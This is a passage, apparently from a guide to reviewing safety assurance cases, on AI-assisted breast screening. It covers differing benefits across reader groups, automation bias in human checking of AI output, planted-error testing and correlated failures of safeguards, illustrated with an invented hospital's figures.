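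Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of AI advice in medicine, each with at least 30 participants, and found more mixed results. Experts and non-experts improved by a similar amount in nine studies, non-experts improved more in six, and experts improved more in two. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

A large experiment on chest X-rays casts more doubt on any simple rule for predicting which users AI will help. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested 140 radiologists and found that AI helped some and hindered others. None of years of experience, specialist training or familiarity with AI tools predicted who would gain, and weaker readers did not consistently gain more than stronger ones.

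Experts may resist bad advice better than novices, but it can still mislead them. Imaging Technology News (2023) reported an experiment in which radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from almost 80% to less than 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 45.5% among experienced ones. The type of error also matters. In a study covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), experienced readers judged the software's false alarms well but tended to miss cancers that it had missed.

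Jackson and colleagues offer an explanation for the conflicting results. Experts tend to accept AI advice less often, and whether this helps them depends on how good they are compared with the software. A very good reader has little to gain from weaker software and can do worse by following it, while a poor reader has more to gain. If this is right, the effect depends on the particular software and readers, so authors cannot establish it by citing a study from another hospital.

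### Two groups in the breast-screening example

Suppose that the invented hospital has two kinds of radiologist, experts in breast imaging and generalists, and that each group reads the images of 40 of the 80 women with cancer. A trial at the hospital gives these invented results:

| | Cancers | Missed without software | Missed with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40 | 8%, or 3.2 | 10%, or 4.0 |
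| Generalists | 40 | 32%, or 12.8 | 11%, or 4.4 |
| Total | 80 | 20%, or 16.0 | 10.5%, or 8.4 |

The software almost halves the number of missed cancers, although the experts do worse with it. Anyone who saw only the totals would conclude that it helps the hospital's radiologists.

The total of 8.4 is also above the hospital's limit of 6. The case's predicted total of 5.2 relied on the assumption that radiologists would catch as many unmarked cancers with the software as without it. The trial result is a rebutting defeater for the top claim.

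The hospital could let the experts work without the software and give it only to the generalists. The expected total would then be 3.2 + 4.4 = 7.6, which is lower but still too high. The hospital would not see this option without results for each group.

The benefit also depends on the mix of readers. Let *w* be the share of cancers that experts read. If the miss rates stay the same, the expected numbers of missed cancers are:

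- with the software: 80 × [0.10*w* + 0.11(1 − *w*)]
- without the software: 80 × [0.08*w* + 0.32(1 − *w*)]

The two are equal when *w* is about 0.91. In a specialist centre where experts read more than 91% of the cancers, the same software would increase the number missed. Such a centre could not rely on this hospital's average, even if its images and software were identical.

The total can also fall while some patients gain and others lose. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues argue that anyone planning to use such a tool must weigh the possible gain for some patients against the damage to others. Women whose images go to an expert would be slightly worse off with the software, and the case should name the person who has accepted this.

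### Small groups and groups chosen afterwards

Splitting the results leaves fewer people and fewer cases in each group, so the estimates are less certain. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a 2025 review, compared readers by experience, but many of its studies had only one reader in a group. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 review of lung scans, found only one study with separate results for senior readers. Studies also defined "junior" differently, so the review warns against concluding that juniors benefit more.

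Very small groups can give confusing results. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* split seven breast radiologists by experience. With the software, sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points for the three most experienced and fell by the same amount for the other four. This is the reverse of what Povyakalo and colleagues found, but with so few readers it could easily be chance.

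In the invented example, suppose an audit finds that the experts missed 4 of 40 cancers when using the software. The 95% confidence interval for their miss rate runs from about 4% to 23%. This range includes their 8% miss rate without the software, so we can't conclude from the audit whether they do better or worse with it.

The hospital would need far more data to detect the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level, its experts would have to read about 3,200 cancers with the software and another 3,200 without it. They see only 40 cancers for every 10,000 women screened, so the hospital would have to screen 1.6 million women. Detecting the generalists' improvement from 32% to 11% would require only about 60 cancers in each condition.

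A modest trial would therefore probably show a significant gain for generalists and no significant change for experts, even if the experts were getting worse. Reviewers should not treat the lack of a significant change as evidence that experts were unharmed. The interval for consultants in Singapore, for example, includes a small loss.

Authors can also find differences between users that aren't there. If they make 15 independent comparisons and none of the effects is real, they have a 54% chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. Yu and colleagues tested, for each of 15 findings on X-rays, whether a radiologist's unaided error predicted the benefit from AI. Three of the links were significant before the team corrected for the number of comparisons, but none were afterwards.

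Yu and colleagues also showed that measuring skill and benefit on the same cases can mislead. Weaker readers appeared to gain significantly more from AI when measured this way, but the link between skill and benefit was no longer significant when the team measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. Reviewers should ask for separate sets whenever authors group people by test results. The reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues lacks this separation.

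### Choosing the groups in advance

A reviewer should list the user groups before seeing any results, and ask for proof that the authors did the same, such as a dated analysis plan. Groups found only after seeing the results can suggest a new trial but should not support a claim in the case.

The best way to group users is by facts that the hospital knows before anyone uses the software and could act on, such as specialist training, the number of mammograms a person reads each year, or months of experience with the tool. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, is a good model. It sorted staff into fifths by the ratings customers had given them before the AI was introduced. The lowest-rated fifth then used the tool for 39.3% of their work and the highest-rated for 18.3%, so the same software changed the two groups' work differently.

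Obvious labels for readers can mislead. Hall reports that in the study by McCabe and colleagues, the generalists had a median of 19 years' experience and the specialists 11. Grouping readers by years of experience alone would have counted many of the generalists as the experts.

Two or three groups are usually enough, each with a stated reason why the software might affect it differently. For the hospital, a reviewer might choose experts and generalists, and divide the cancers into easy and difficult by how often a separate panel of readers misses them.

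If the data are too few, the reviewer can ask the authors to do one or more of these things:

- Collect more readings from stored images, with the same people reading each image both with and without the software. This takes far fewer women than waiting for new cancers, though 50 readings of one image tell less than single readings of 50 images.
- State in advance the largest loss that would be acceptable for any group, and show that the confidence interval rules out anything worse.
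- Repeat the sum with the unfavourable end of each group's interval, to see whether the top claim still holds.
- Narrow the claim to the groups with enough data, and have the others work without the software for now.

If none of these is possible, the missing result is a residual doubt, and the case should give a date by which the hospital will have collected more data.

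## Checking the claim that a person will catch the machine's errors

Many assurance cases rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. The breast-screening case relies on radiologists to find 80% of the cancers that the software leaves unmarked, but that figure comes from radiologists working without software. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review a machine's output as reliably as such arrangements require.

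The main reason a person may miss the machine's errors is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. It can lead to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the aid gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows the aid's wrong advice.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives an example of each from aviation. A pilot who relies on the autopilot may fail to notice that the plane is drifting from its planned altitude, even though the altimeter shows it. In a 1992 simulator experiment, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

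A case needs separate figures for errors of omission and errors of commission. A woman can go untreated if the reader misses a cancer that the screening software failed to mark (omission), or be sent for needless tests if the reader accepts the software's mark on healthy tissue (commission). The hospital's limit is on missed cancers, so its case depends mostly on errors of omission.

### The broad and the strict definition

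CSET defines automation bias broadly, as relying too much on an automated system. Bloomfield and colleagues define it more strictly, as doing a task worse with the technology than without it. The two definitions call for different experiments. Researchers can compare people's accuracy after right and wrong advice to show that the advice sways them. To show that the aid makes people perform worse, researchers also need to know how well people do on the same images without it.

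Suppose readers are right 60% of the time without advice, 80% after right advice and 60% after wrong advice. Their accuracy is 20 percentage points lower after wrong advice than after right advice, but no lower than it is without advice.

Even under the strict definition, the answer depends on which occasions we count. An aid can improve people's results overall and still make them worse at catching the errors that it makes itself. To test a claim that a person will catch those errors, a reviewer needs the conditional miss rate:

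conditional miss rate = machine failures that the person also misses / all machine failures

If this rate is higher with the aid than without it for the same machine failures, the aid has made people worse at the job the assurance case relies on them to do.

### Complacency and reasonable reliance

Complacency is closely related to automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues use the term to mean that people detect fewer malfunctions when they supervise automation than when they do the work by hand. A mistake counts as automation bias only if the person also had evidence within reach that the machine was wrong. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when no instrument contradicts it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

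They count evidence as within reach if someone with the right expertise could recognise it with reasonable effort. Their definition therefore excludes errors that people make under an impossible workload. Reviewers should still count those errors, because they also leave the woman's cancer undetected.

It can also be reasonable to follow an aid that is usually right, even though this will sometimes cause mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 aided estimates, the specialists adopted a recommendation that contradicted their independent assessment. This made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. A reviewer who saw only the 38 worse estimates would think that following the AI never helped.

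Surveys of trust also cannot establish whether a person will catch the machine's errors. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. If a hospital offers a survey showing that its radiologists have a healthy scepticism about the software, the reviewer still needs to know how many of the software's errors they catch.

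### What is wrong with deferring to a machine

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak and a strong kind. In the weak kind, a person follows the machine without checking the available evidence, which can amount to negligence. In the strong kind, the person has seen evidence against the machine and follows it anyway. They call this deference, meaning that the person treats the machine's judgement as more authoritative simply because it is the machine's.

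The authors argue that whether someone trusts a system too much depends on how good the system is, not on how confident the person feels. They are answering the objection that strong automation bias may not exist, since deferring to a usually accurate system seems rational for someone unsure of their own judgement, and few people would follow advice they were certain was wrong. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income will repay. The officer knows that the AI system has seen few such applicants, but follows its advice to treat the applicant as high-risk. The authors count this decision as biased because the officer knew of a reason to distrust the system in this case.

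They also cite a 2024 experiment with a trust game. Among players who had judged that their partner was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated after receiving advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

Jovchevski and colleagues make two moral objections to strong automation bias, apart from the loss of skill that heavy use of automation can cause. The first is that it undermines people's autonomy. A radiologist who believes a lung nodule is suspicious, but discharges the patient because the software classed it as benign, acts against their own belief. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument does not cover people who are unsure what to believe. For those people, the second objection is that someone who keeps deferring to the machine after repeated errors may have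 stopped revising their beliefs in light of the evidence. An organisation can encourage this by making it difficult to disagree with the machine, until staff no longer see themselves as entitled to decide.

The other objection is that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty to judge each case individually. The fact that a system is usually right is a reason to trust it, but is not information about this particular patient. The paper even argues that a fatal error is more troubling when a person defers to a machine than when a fully autonomous machine makes it. That is debatable, since the victim is harmed just as badly.

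The point about reasons matters more for an assurance case. If a radiologist clears an image because the software has a good record, the hospital is in effect relying on the software twice. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at something they cannot check. In that situation, the assurance case should drop the claim that a person will catch the errors and rest on the machine's own record.

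### Experiments before 2025

In 1999 Skitka and colleagues published an early experiment on a simulated flight task. Volunteers with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid did worse at monitoring than volunteers without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, found a similar effect among professionals. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with the help of a program's output. Thirty of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers had chosen them so that the program was wrong about half. The results were unexpected, so the team asked 19 other readers to judge the same images without the program. The readers with the program caught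 significantly fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the program had failed to mark correctly.

This comparison fits the strict definition because both groups saw the same images. However, the two studies had different participants, so differences in skill may explain part of the gap. The program was also wrong far more often than readers would expect in ordinary work.

Jovchevski and colleagues report a 2017 experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with simulated software. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with no advice. The students had checked less of the information that would have exposed the mistakes.

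In the best-known recent experiment on mammograms, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), wrong suggestions sharply reduced the accuracy of both inexperienced and experienced radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

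Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI. The experiment therefore shows that wrong AI advice strongly influences radiologists, but not how much worse they did with it than they would have done without it.

A reviewer should ask how often people were right without the machine on exactly the cases that it got wrong. A study can measure unaided performance without reporting this. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer*, from 2020, unaided pathologists were right on 76% of the harder cases. With the software, they were right on 95% of the harder cases that it classified correctly, but on only 31% of those that it got wrong. The 76% and the 31% aren't directly comparable, because the 76% is an average over all the harder cases, and the ones the software got wrong may also have been the hardest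 for people.

### Trials of 2025 and 2026

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

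Doctors who received flawed AI recommendations scored 73.3% for their reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received correct ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors who received flawed recommendations also named the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI.

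This trial also doesn't show how the doctors would have done without AI, because the control group received correct AI advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below its level without AI.

An eye-tracking study helps to explain how people miss cancers that an AI has missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The readers fixed their eyes on the cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that they were searching less thoroughly.

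### Results that point the other way

Some studies find little or no automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI pointed to an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of scans as normal, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as normal both times. That result comes from only 30 readings in each condition, and because it concerns false alarms, it cannot show that experienced readers would find an aneurysm the AI had missed.

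*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 20 people each scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. They decided correctly whether to recommend a biopsy 69.8% of the time before seeing the AI's result and 69.2% of the time afterwards. The AI's own accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on who did the scan. With only five patients, the experiment is weak evidence that AI advice has no effect.

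People can also rely too little on a machine. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* cites an earlier trial in which 50 doctors did not diagnose significantly better with a language model than with conventional resources, although the model did better on its own. This is a reason for the screening hospital to be careful with remedies, because radiologists who become more sceptical of the software in general may catch more of its errors but also dismiss more of the cancers it marks correctly.

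### Causes in the user, the design and the organisation

CSET sorts the causes of automation bias into three levels:

- The user: what people know about the system, how much experience they have, and how far they trust it and themselves.
- The technical design: how the system presents information, raises alarms and responds to the user.
- The organisation: training, procedures, targets and policies on how to use the system.

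CSET's organisational example is the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which can identify a threat and fire without human input or wait for a person to approve each launch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft and killed three people. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said training consisted of rote drills instead of practice in judgement. The system had also performed well in the Gulf War. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the attack on a misidentified target.

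The US Navy gave people a larger role in its similar AEGIS system and taught them that parts of it could fail, but teaching people to distrust a machine does not ensure that they will notice when it is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military aircraft.

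A case that deals with only one level can therefore leave the main cause in place. If a hospital trains its radiologists to check unmarked images but sets a reading target that leaves no time to do so, the problem lies with the organisation, and more training is unlikely to help.

### Why training and vigilance are weak evidence

The claim that a person will catch the machine's errors often rests on statements that the operator is trained and stays vigilant. A reviewer can ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. A hospital would have certificates, attendance records and a written instruction to examine every image whether its radiologists caught 80% of the software's errors or 20%. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and its logarithm, which is Good's measure of the weight of evidence, is close to zero.

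The experiments give little reason to assume that training makes people immune to automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had learned how to evaluate AI output critically, and still did worse when the output was wrong. Pilots and radiologists are also highly trained. A review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues reports that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, so distraction is not the whole explanation.

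Vigilance does not guarantee that a person will catch the machine's errors either. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a health informatics case study in which operators were still prone to errors that the technology induced, even if they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said that they did not trust it. Rosbach's pathologists had reached correct assessments of their own before deciding in favour of the AI's wrong ones, so a failure to look did not cause their errors.

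Training records are still worth having, because a hospital that has not trained its staff has an obvious gap. But to support a conditional miss rate, the authors need to have counted how often people caught errors.

### Testing people with planted errors

The most direct way to measure a conditional miss rate is to give people work that contains known machine errors, without telling them where the errors are. For the hospital, this means adding images of cancers the software missed to the radiologists' ordinary lists. Radiologists should read the same images with and without the software, with random assignment of who reads which images in each condition. If the same person reads an image twice, the readings should be several weeks apart.

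The test should use errors that the software really makes. If researchers just removed the marks from easy cancers, radiologists would probably catch more of them than of the software's real misses, which are likely to be harder. The test also needs some false marks on healthy tissue to measure errors of commission.

The frequency of errors is harder to reproduce in a test. The invented hospital expects only 8 unmarked cancers in 10,000 women, or one in 1,250 examinations. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and for half of the written cases in the Pakistani trial. People who see errors that often may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work.

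Radiologists may also behave differently when they see many cancers, whatever the software does. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* tested radiologists without AI on a set of images with an unusually high share of cancers. They had markedly higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. Such a test can therefore make radiologists look better at catching cancers than they are in routine screening.

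Testing at the natural frequency of unmarked cancers would be impractical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the conditional miss rate from 40% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs about 97 readings of unmarked cancers in each condition. That would take about 121,000 examinations per condition at the natural rate, or about 9,700 if the hospital planted one such image in every 100. The hospital could then repeat part of the test at a lower rate to see whether radiologists miss a larger share of these cancers.

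The test should also use a normal workload, with the usual time limits, interruptions and long shifts. In Rosbach's study, time pressure did not make pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates were further from the truth than without time pressure. A test without time pressure could therefore estimate the number of errors correctly but underestimate how serious they are.

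The review of thyroid diagnosis recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision, so that researchers can count the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. But asking for a first decision changes how people work. Unless the hospital will require first decisions in daily use, it should measure the miss rate in ordinary conditions and record first decisions in a separate part of the test.

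Recording people's confidence is also worthwhile. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes kept their rating after seeing the AI's output but changed how confident they were in that rating, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Final ratings alone would not show this change.

The radiologists should agree in advance to receive planted images, and the hospital needs a reliable way to remove those images before anyone sends out a result. If the hospital cannot run a test like this, it can audit the cancers found after a normal screening result. The audit would show which of these the software had left unmarked, but it takes much longer and doesn't show how radiologists would have read the same images without the software.

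### Automation bias in the breast-screening example

Suppose that the invented hospital runs such a test on cancers that its software fails to mark. Radiologists working unaided miss 40% of them. Radiologists working with the software miss 60%. If the hospital's other figures stay the same, the sum changes as follows:

| Miss rate for unmarked cancers | Missed among 8 unmarked | Missed among 72 marked | Total |
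|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, the figure in the case | 1.6 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 40%, measured without the software | 3.2 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| 60%, measured with the software | 4.8 | 3.6 | 8.4 |

The rise from 20% to 40% is due to the difficulty of the cancers, not automation bias. The hospital calculated the 20% from all cancers, and the ones the software fails to mark are harder for people too. The rise from 40% to 60% is automation bias in the strict sense, because the radiologists were judging the same cancers and only the presence of the software differed. They may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or dismissed a suspicion because the software had not marked anything. Either way, the software causes them to miss 1.6 cancers they would otherwise have caught.

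The software still does more good than harm. Unaided radiologists miss 16 of the 80 cancers: 3.2 of the 8 that the software would leave unmarked and 12.8 of the other 72. With the software, they miss 1.6 more of the 8 but 9.2 fewer of the 72, so they find 7.6 more cancers overall.

The case nevertheless fails, because 8.4 is above the limit of 6. If *m* is the conditional miss rate with the software, the total is 8*m* + 3.6, which stays within the limit only if *m* is 30% or less. Removing all the automation bias would still leave *m* at 40% and the total at 6.8. To meet its limit, the hospital would also have to improve the software, reduce the number of marked cancers that radiologists dismiss, or help radiologists find cancers that they now miss unaided.

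### What trials show about the remedies

Training is the most common remedy, but 20 hours of it did not protect doctors from wrong advice in the Pakistani trial. Every participant had received the training, so the trial could not show whether they would have done even worse without it. Clinicians have also followed wrong advice after simple warnings that the system was unreliable, according to chest X-ray research cited in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review.

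Dratsch, in comments reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions. Some experimental evidence supports this. Jovchevski and colleagues describe work by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for accuracy or for their overall performance. Holding them accountable only for a tracking exercise, which was one part of the task, did not help, so a hospital that judges its radiologists on reading speed should not expect the same benefit.

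Jovchevski and colleagues cite studies in which explaining a machine's suggestions did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong ones, and sometimes made them more likely to do so. In one experiment, an explanation of why an aid might err increased participants' trust in it, even though they had learned that it made twice as many errors as they did. A reviewer should therefore not accept "the software explains its marks" as evidence that radiologists will spot the wrong ones.

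There is better evidence for showing people how far to trust each recommendation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

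The interval includes a very small benefit, and because Qazi and colleagues tested the two signals together, we cannot tell which of them helped. Other language models may also spot errors planted by researchers more easily than errors that all the models are prone to make. In breast screening, software that leaves a cancer unmarked has usually found little that looks suspicious, so its confidence score may only reassure the radiologist.

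Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). Some people will therefore give up a correct answer when the AI is wrong, even after deciding first. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so it cannot show how much deciding first helped.

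In the hospital's case, deciding first could bring the conditional miss rate down towards the unaided 40%, provided radiologists searched as carefully as they would without the software and kept to their suspicions after seeing its output. Deciding first would also take more time. In the study of cancer-enriched images, radiologists spent 38% less time on each examination with AI than without it, and a hospital that relies on such savings may not want to give them up.

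Jovchevski and colleagues propose two ways of making people think harder before they accept a machine's advice. A "reflection machine" prompts them with questions, such as whether another diagnosis would fit. The other method builds defeaters into the software, so that when it recommends one diagnosis, it might also display test results that point to another. They acknowledge that too many of these prompts could overload people, who might then click through them as a formality. They offer no trial in which either method reduced errors, so a hospital that adopted one would need to repeat the planted-error test with it in place. The hospital's case would pass only if its radiologists missed no more than about 20 cancers in 100 readings, which would keep the 95% confidence interval below 30%.

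## Checking whether safeguards and arguments are independent

The screening hospital estimates how many cancers its software and its radiologists will both miss by multiplying the software's miss rate of 10% by the radiologists' 20%. This is correct only if the two are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Authors also assume independence when they offer two arguments for the same claim and count the second as a separate reason to believe it. If they are wrong, they underestimate the chance that both arguments will fail.

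### How often a machine and a person fail together

For a machine and a person who checks its work:

P(both fail) = P(machine fails) × P(person fails | machine fails)

This is true whether or not the two are independent. The last term is the conditional miss rate. Authors who assume independence replace it with the person's overall miss rate, which is usually easier to find.

The overall rate tends to be too low because some cases are difficult for machines and people alike. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled this for radiologists who use software that marks mammograms. Let *m* be the probability that the machine fails on a particular case, and *h* the probability that the person does. If the machine's output does not affect the person, both fail on that case with probability *m* × *h*. The average over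 all cases, weighted by how often each kind occurs, is:

P(both fail) = mean(*m* × *h*) = mean(*m*) × mean(*h*) + cov(*m*, *h*)

The covariance, cov(*m*, *h*), is positive if the machine and the person tend to do badly on the same cases, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. Software that is especially good at finding the cancers radiologists overlook could therefore be very useful even if it is much worse at finding the rest.

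This way of modelling comes from research on software. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions will not all fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that even when the teams never communicate, their programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

### Easy and difficult cancers in the breast-screening example

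Suppose that 64 of the invented hospital's 80 cancers are easy to see and 16 are hard, and that the radiologists read the images without the software's marks.

| | Cancers | Software misses | Radiologist misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64 | 5%, or 3.2 | 10%, or 6.4 | 0.5%, or 0.32 |
| Difficult | 16 | 30%, or 4.8 | 60%, or 9.6 | 18%, or 2.88 |
| Total | 80 | 10%, or 8.0 | 20%, or 16.0 | 4%, or 3.2 |

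Within each row, the software and the radiologist fail independently, so we can multiply their miss rates. We cannot multiply the total miss rates, because 10% times 20% is 2%, but 4% of the cancers are missed by both. The difference of two percentage points is the covariance. The radiologist misses 3.2 of the 8 cancers that the software leaves unmarked, a conditional miss rate of 40%, because most of those 8 are difficult.

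Each additional safeguard of the same kind helps less. Suppose a second radiologist, with the same miss rates as the first, reads every image without knowing what the first decided. The software and the first radiologist have both missed 3.2 cancers, of which 2.88 are difficult. The second radiologist would miss 0.32 × 0.10 + 2.88 × 0.60, or about 1.8 of these (55%), despite missing only 20% of cancers overall. A hospital that assumed independence would expect the software and both radiologists to miss 0.3 of the 80 cancers, about a sixth of the true figure.

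With a conditional miss rate of 40% instead of 20%, the hospital's calculation gives 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.085, or 6.8 missed cancers instead of 5.2. Shared difficulty alone therefore pushes the total over the limit of 6. Automation bias, which raised the rate to 60% in the planted-error test, brings the total to 8.4.

### Why the covariance is not enough

The covariance accounts for shared difficulty but not for automation bias, because the formula requires that the software's output does not affect how the radiologist reads the image. Strigini and colleagues first tried a model that kept this requirement, in which the software and the radiologist each look for suspicious features and the radiologist then judges whatever either has found. They concluded that the model was unsafe to use because radiologists may not search and judge in separate steps, so nobody could measure the error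 rate for each, and because the software's marks might affect both steps.

They replaced it with a formula that allows the software to influence the reader in any way:

P(person fails) = P(machine succeeds) × P(person fails | machine succeeds) + P(machine fails) × P(person fails | machine fails)

The hospital's own sum has this form, so the formula also shows how much better software could help. If the software marked every cancer and radiologists still dismissed 5% of the marked ones, they would miss 4 of the 80, so improving the software alone could not bring the total below 4. If radiologists miss 60% of the cancers the software doesn't mark, the hospital would meet its limit of 6 if the software missed at most 4.5% of cancers instead of 10%. Strigini and colleagues warn that such predictions are reliable only for small changes, since radiologists may pay less attention as software gets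 better.

The benefit of better software also depends on which cancers it gets better at finding. In an example from Strigini and colleagues, with made-up but realistic figures, 10% of the cancers in ordinary screening are difficult and readers miss 18.9% of all cancers. If the software fails a tenth as often on the easy cancers, readers still miss 18.7%. If it improves by the same factor on the difficult ones, they miss 17.1%. Improving it on easy cancers helps less because readers usually find those even when the software fails. They miss 14% of easy cancers when it succeeds and 18% when it fails, compared with 40% and 90% of difficult ones.

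A conditional miss rate also depends on the mix of cancers. In the same example, difficult cancers make up 20% of those in a trial. The paper's figures imply an overall conditional miss rate of 61% in the trial and 46% in ordinary screening, with the same readers and software. A reviewer should ask for conditional miss rates by difficulty, and for the share of cancers that are difficult where the software will be used.

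A gap such as the one between 40% and 90% could appear even if the software does not influence readers. The cancers in the group labelled "difficult" may still vary in difficulty, and software and readers both tend to find the easier ones and miss the harder ones. Measuring the influence requires a comparison like the hospital's planted-error test.

### Safeguards that share a component

Two safeguards can also fail together because they rely on the same part. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes proposals to give self-driving cars a second AI system that checks whether the main system's planned actions are safe. In the proposals it criticises, both systems use the same computer model of the car's surroundings. If the perception software fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian will be missing from that model, so the second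 system won't be able to react to them either.

Separate sensors, or separate software to interpret them, would weaken this link, but nobody could be sure by how much. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million if they were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this reasoning simplistic, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and engineers keep finding more of them. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) also advise against assuming that failures are independent, and recommend using experimental data on correlation where possible.

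Both works still recommend using different kinds of safeguard together. Authors can take credit for an extra safeguard without claiming that it is independent, as Bloomfield and Rushby show with nuclear power stations. An operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system acts if conditions start to leave the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if they leave it. The safety case relies on the shutdown system to meet the plant's safety target. The authors need only claim that the limitation system makes emergency shutdowns less frequent, which is much easier to support.

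### Arguments with two legs

When an assurance case supports one claim with two separate arguments, engineers call each argument a leg. One leg may consist of test results and the other of a mathematical proof, or two teams may analyse the same evidence without talking to each other. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England used two legs to support a claim about how often its protection software would fail when needed.

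*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) treats a leg of an argument as evidence and assumptions that together support a claim. For example, if a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without failing, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. This assumes that the tests resemble real use. A 1% chance that they do not roughly doubles the doubt about the claim, from 1% to 2%. More tests of the same kind cannot remove the extra doubt, but a second leg with different assumptions might.

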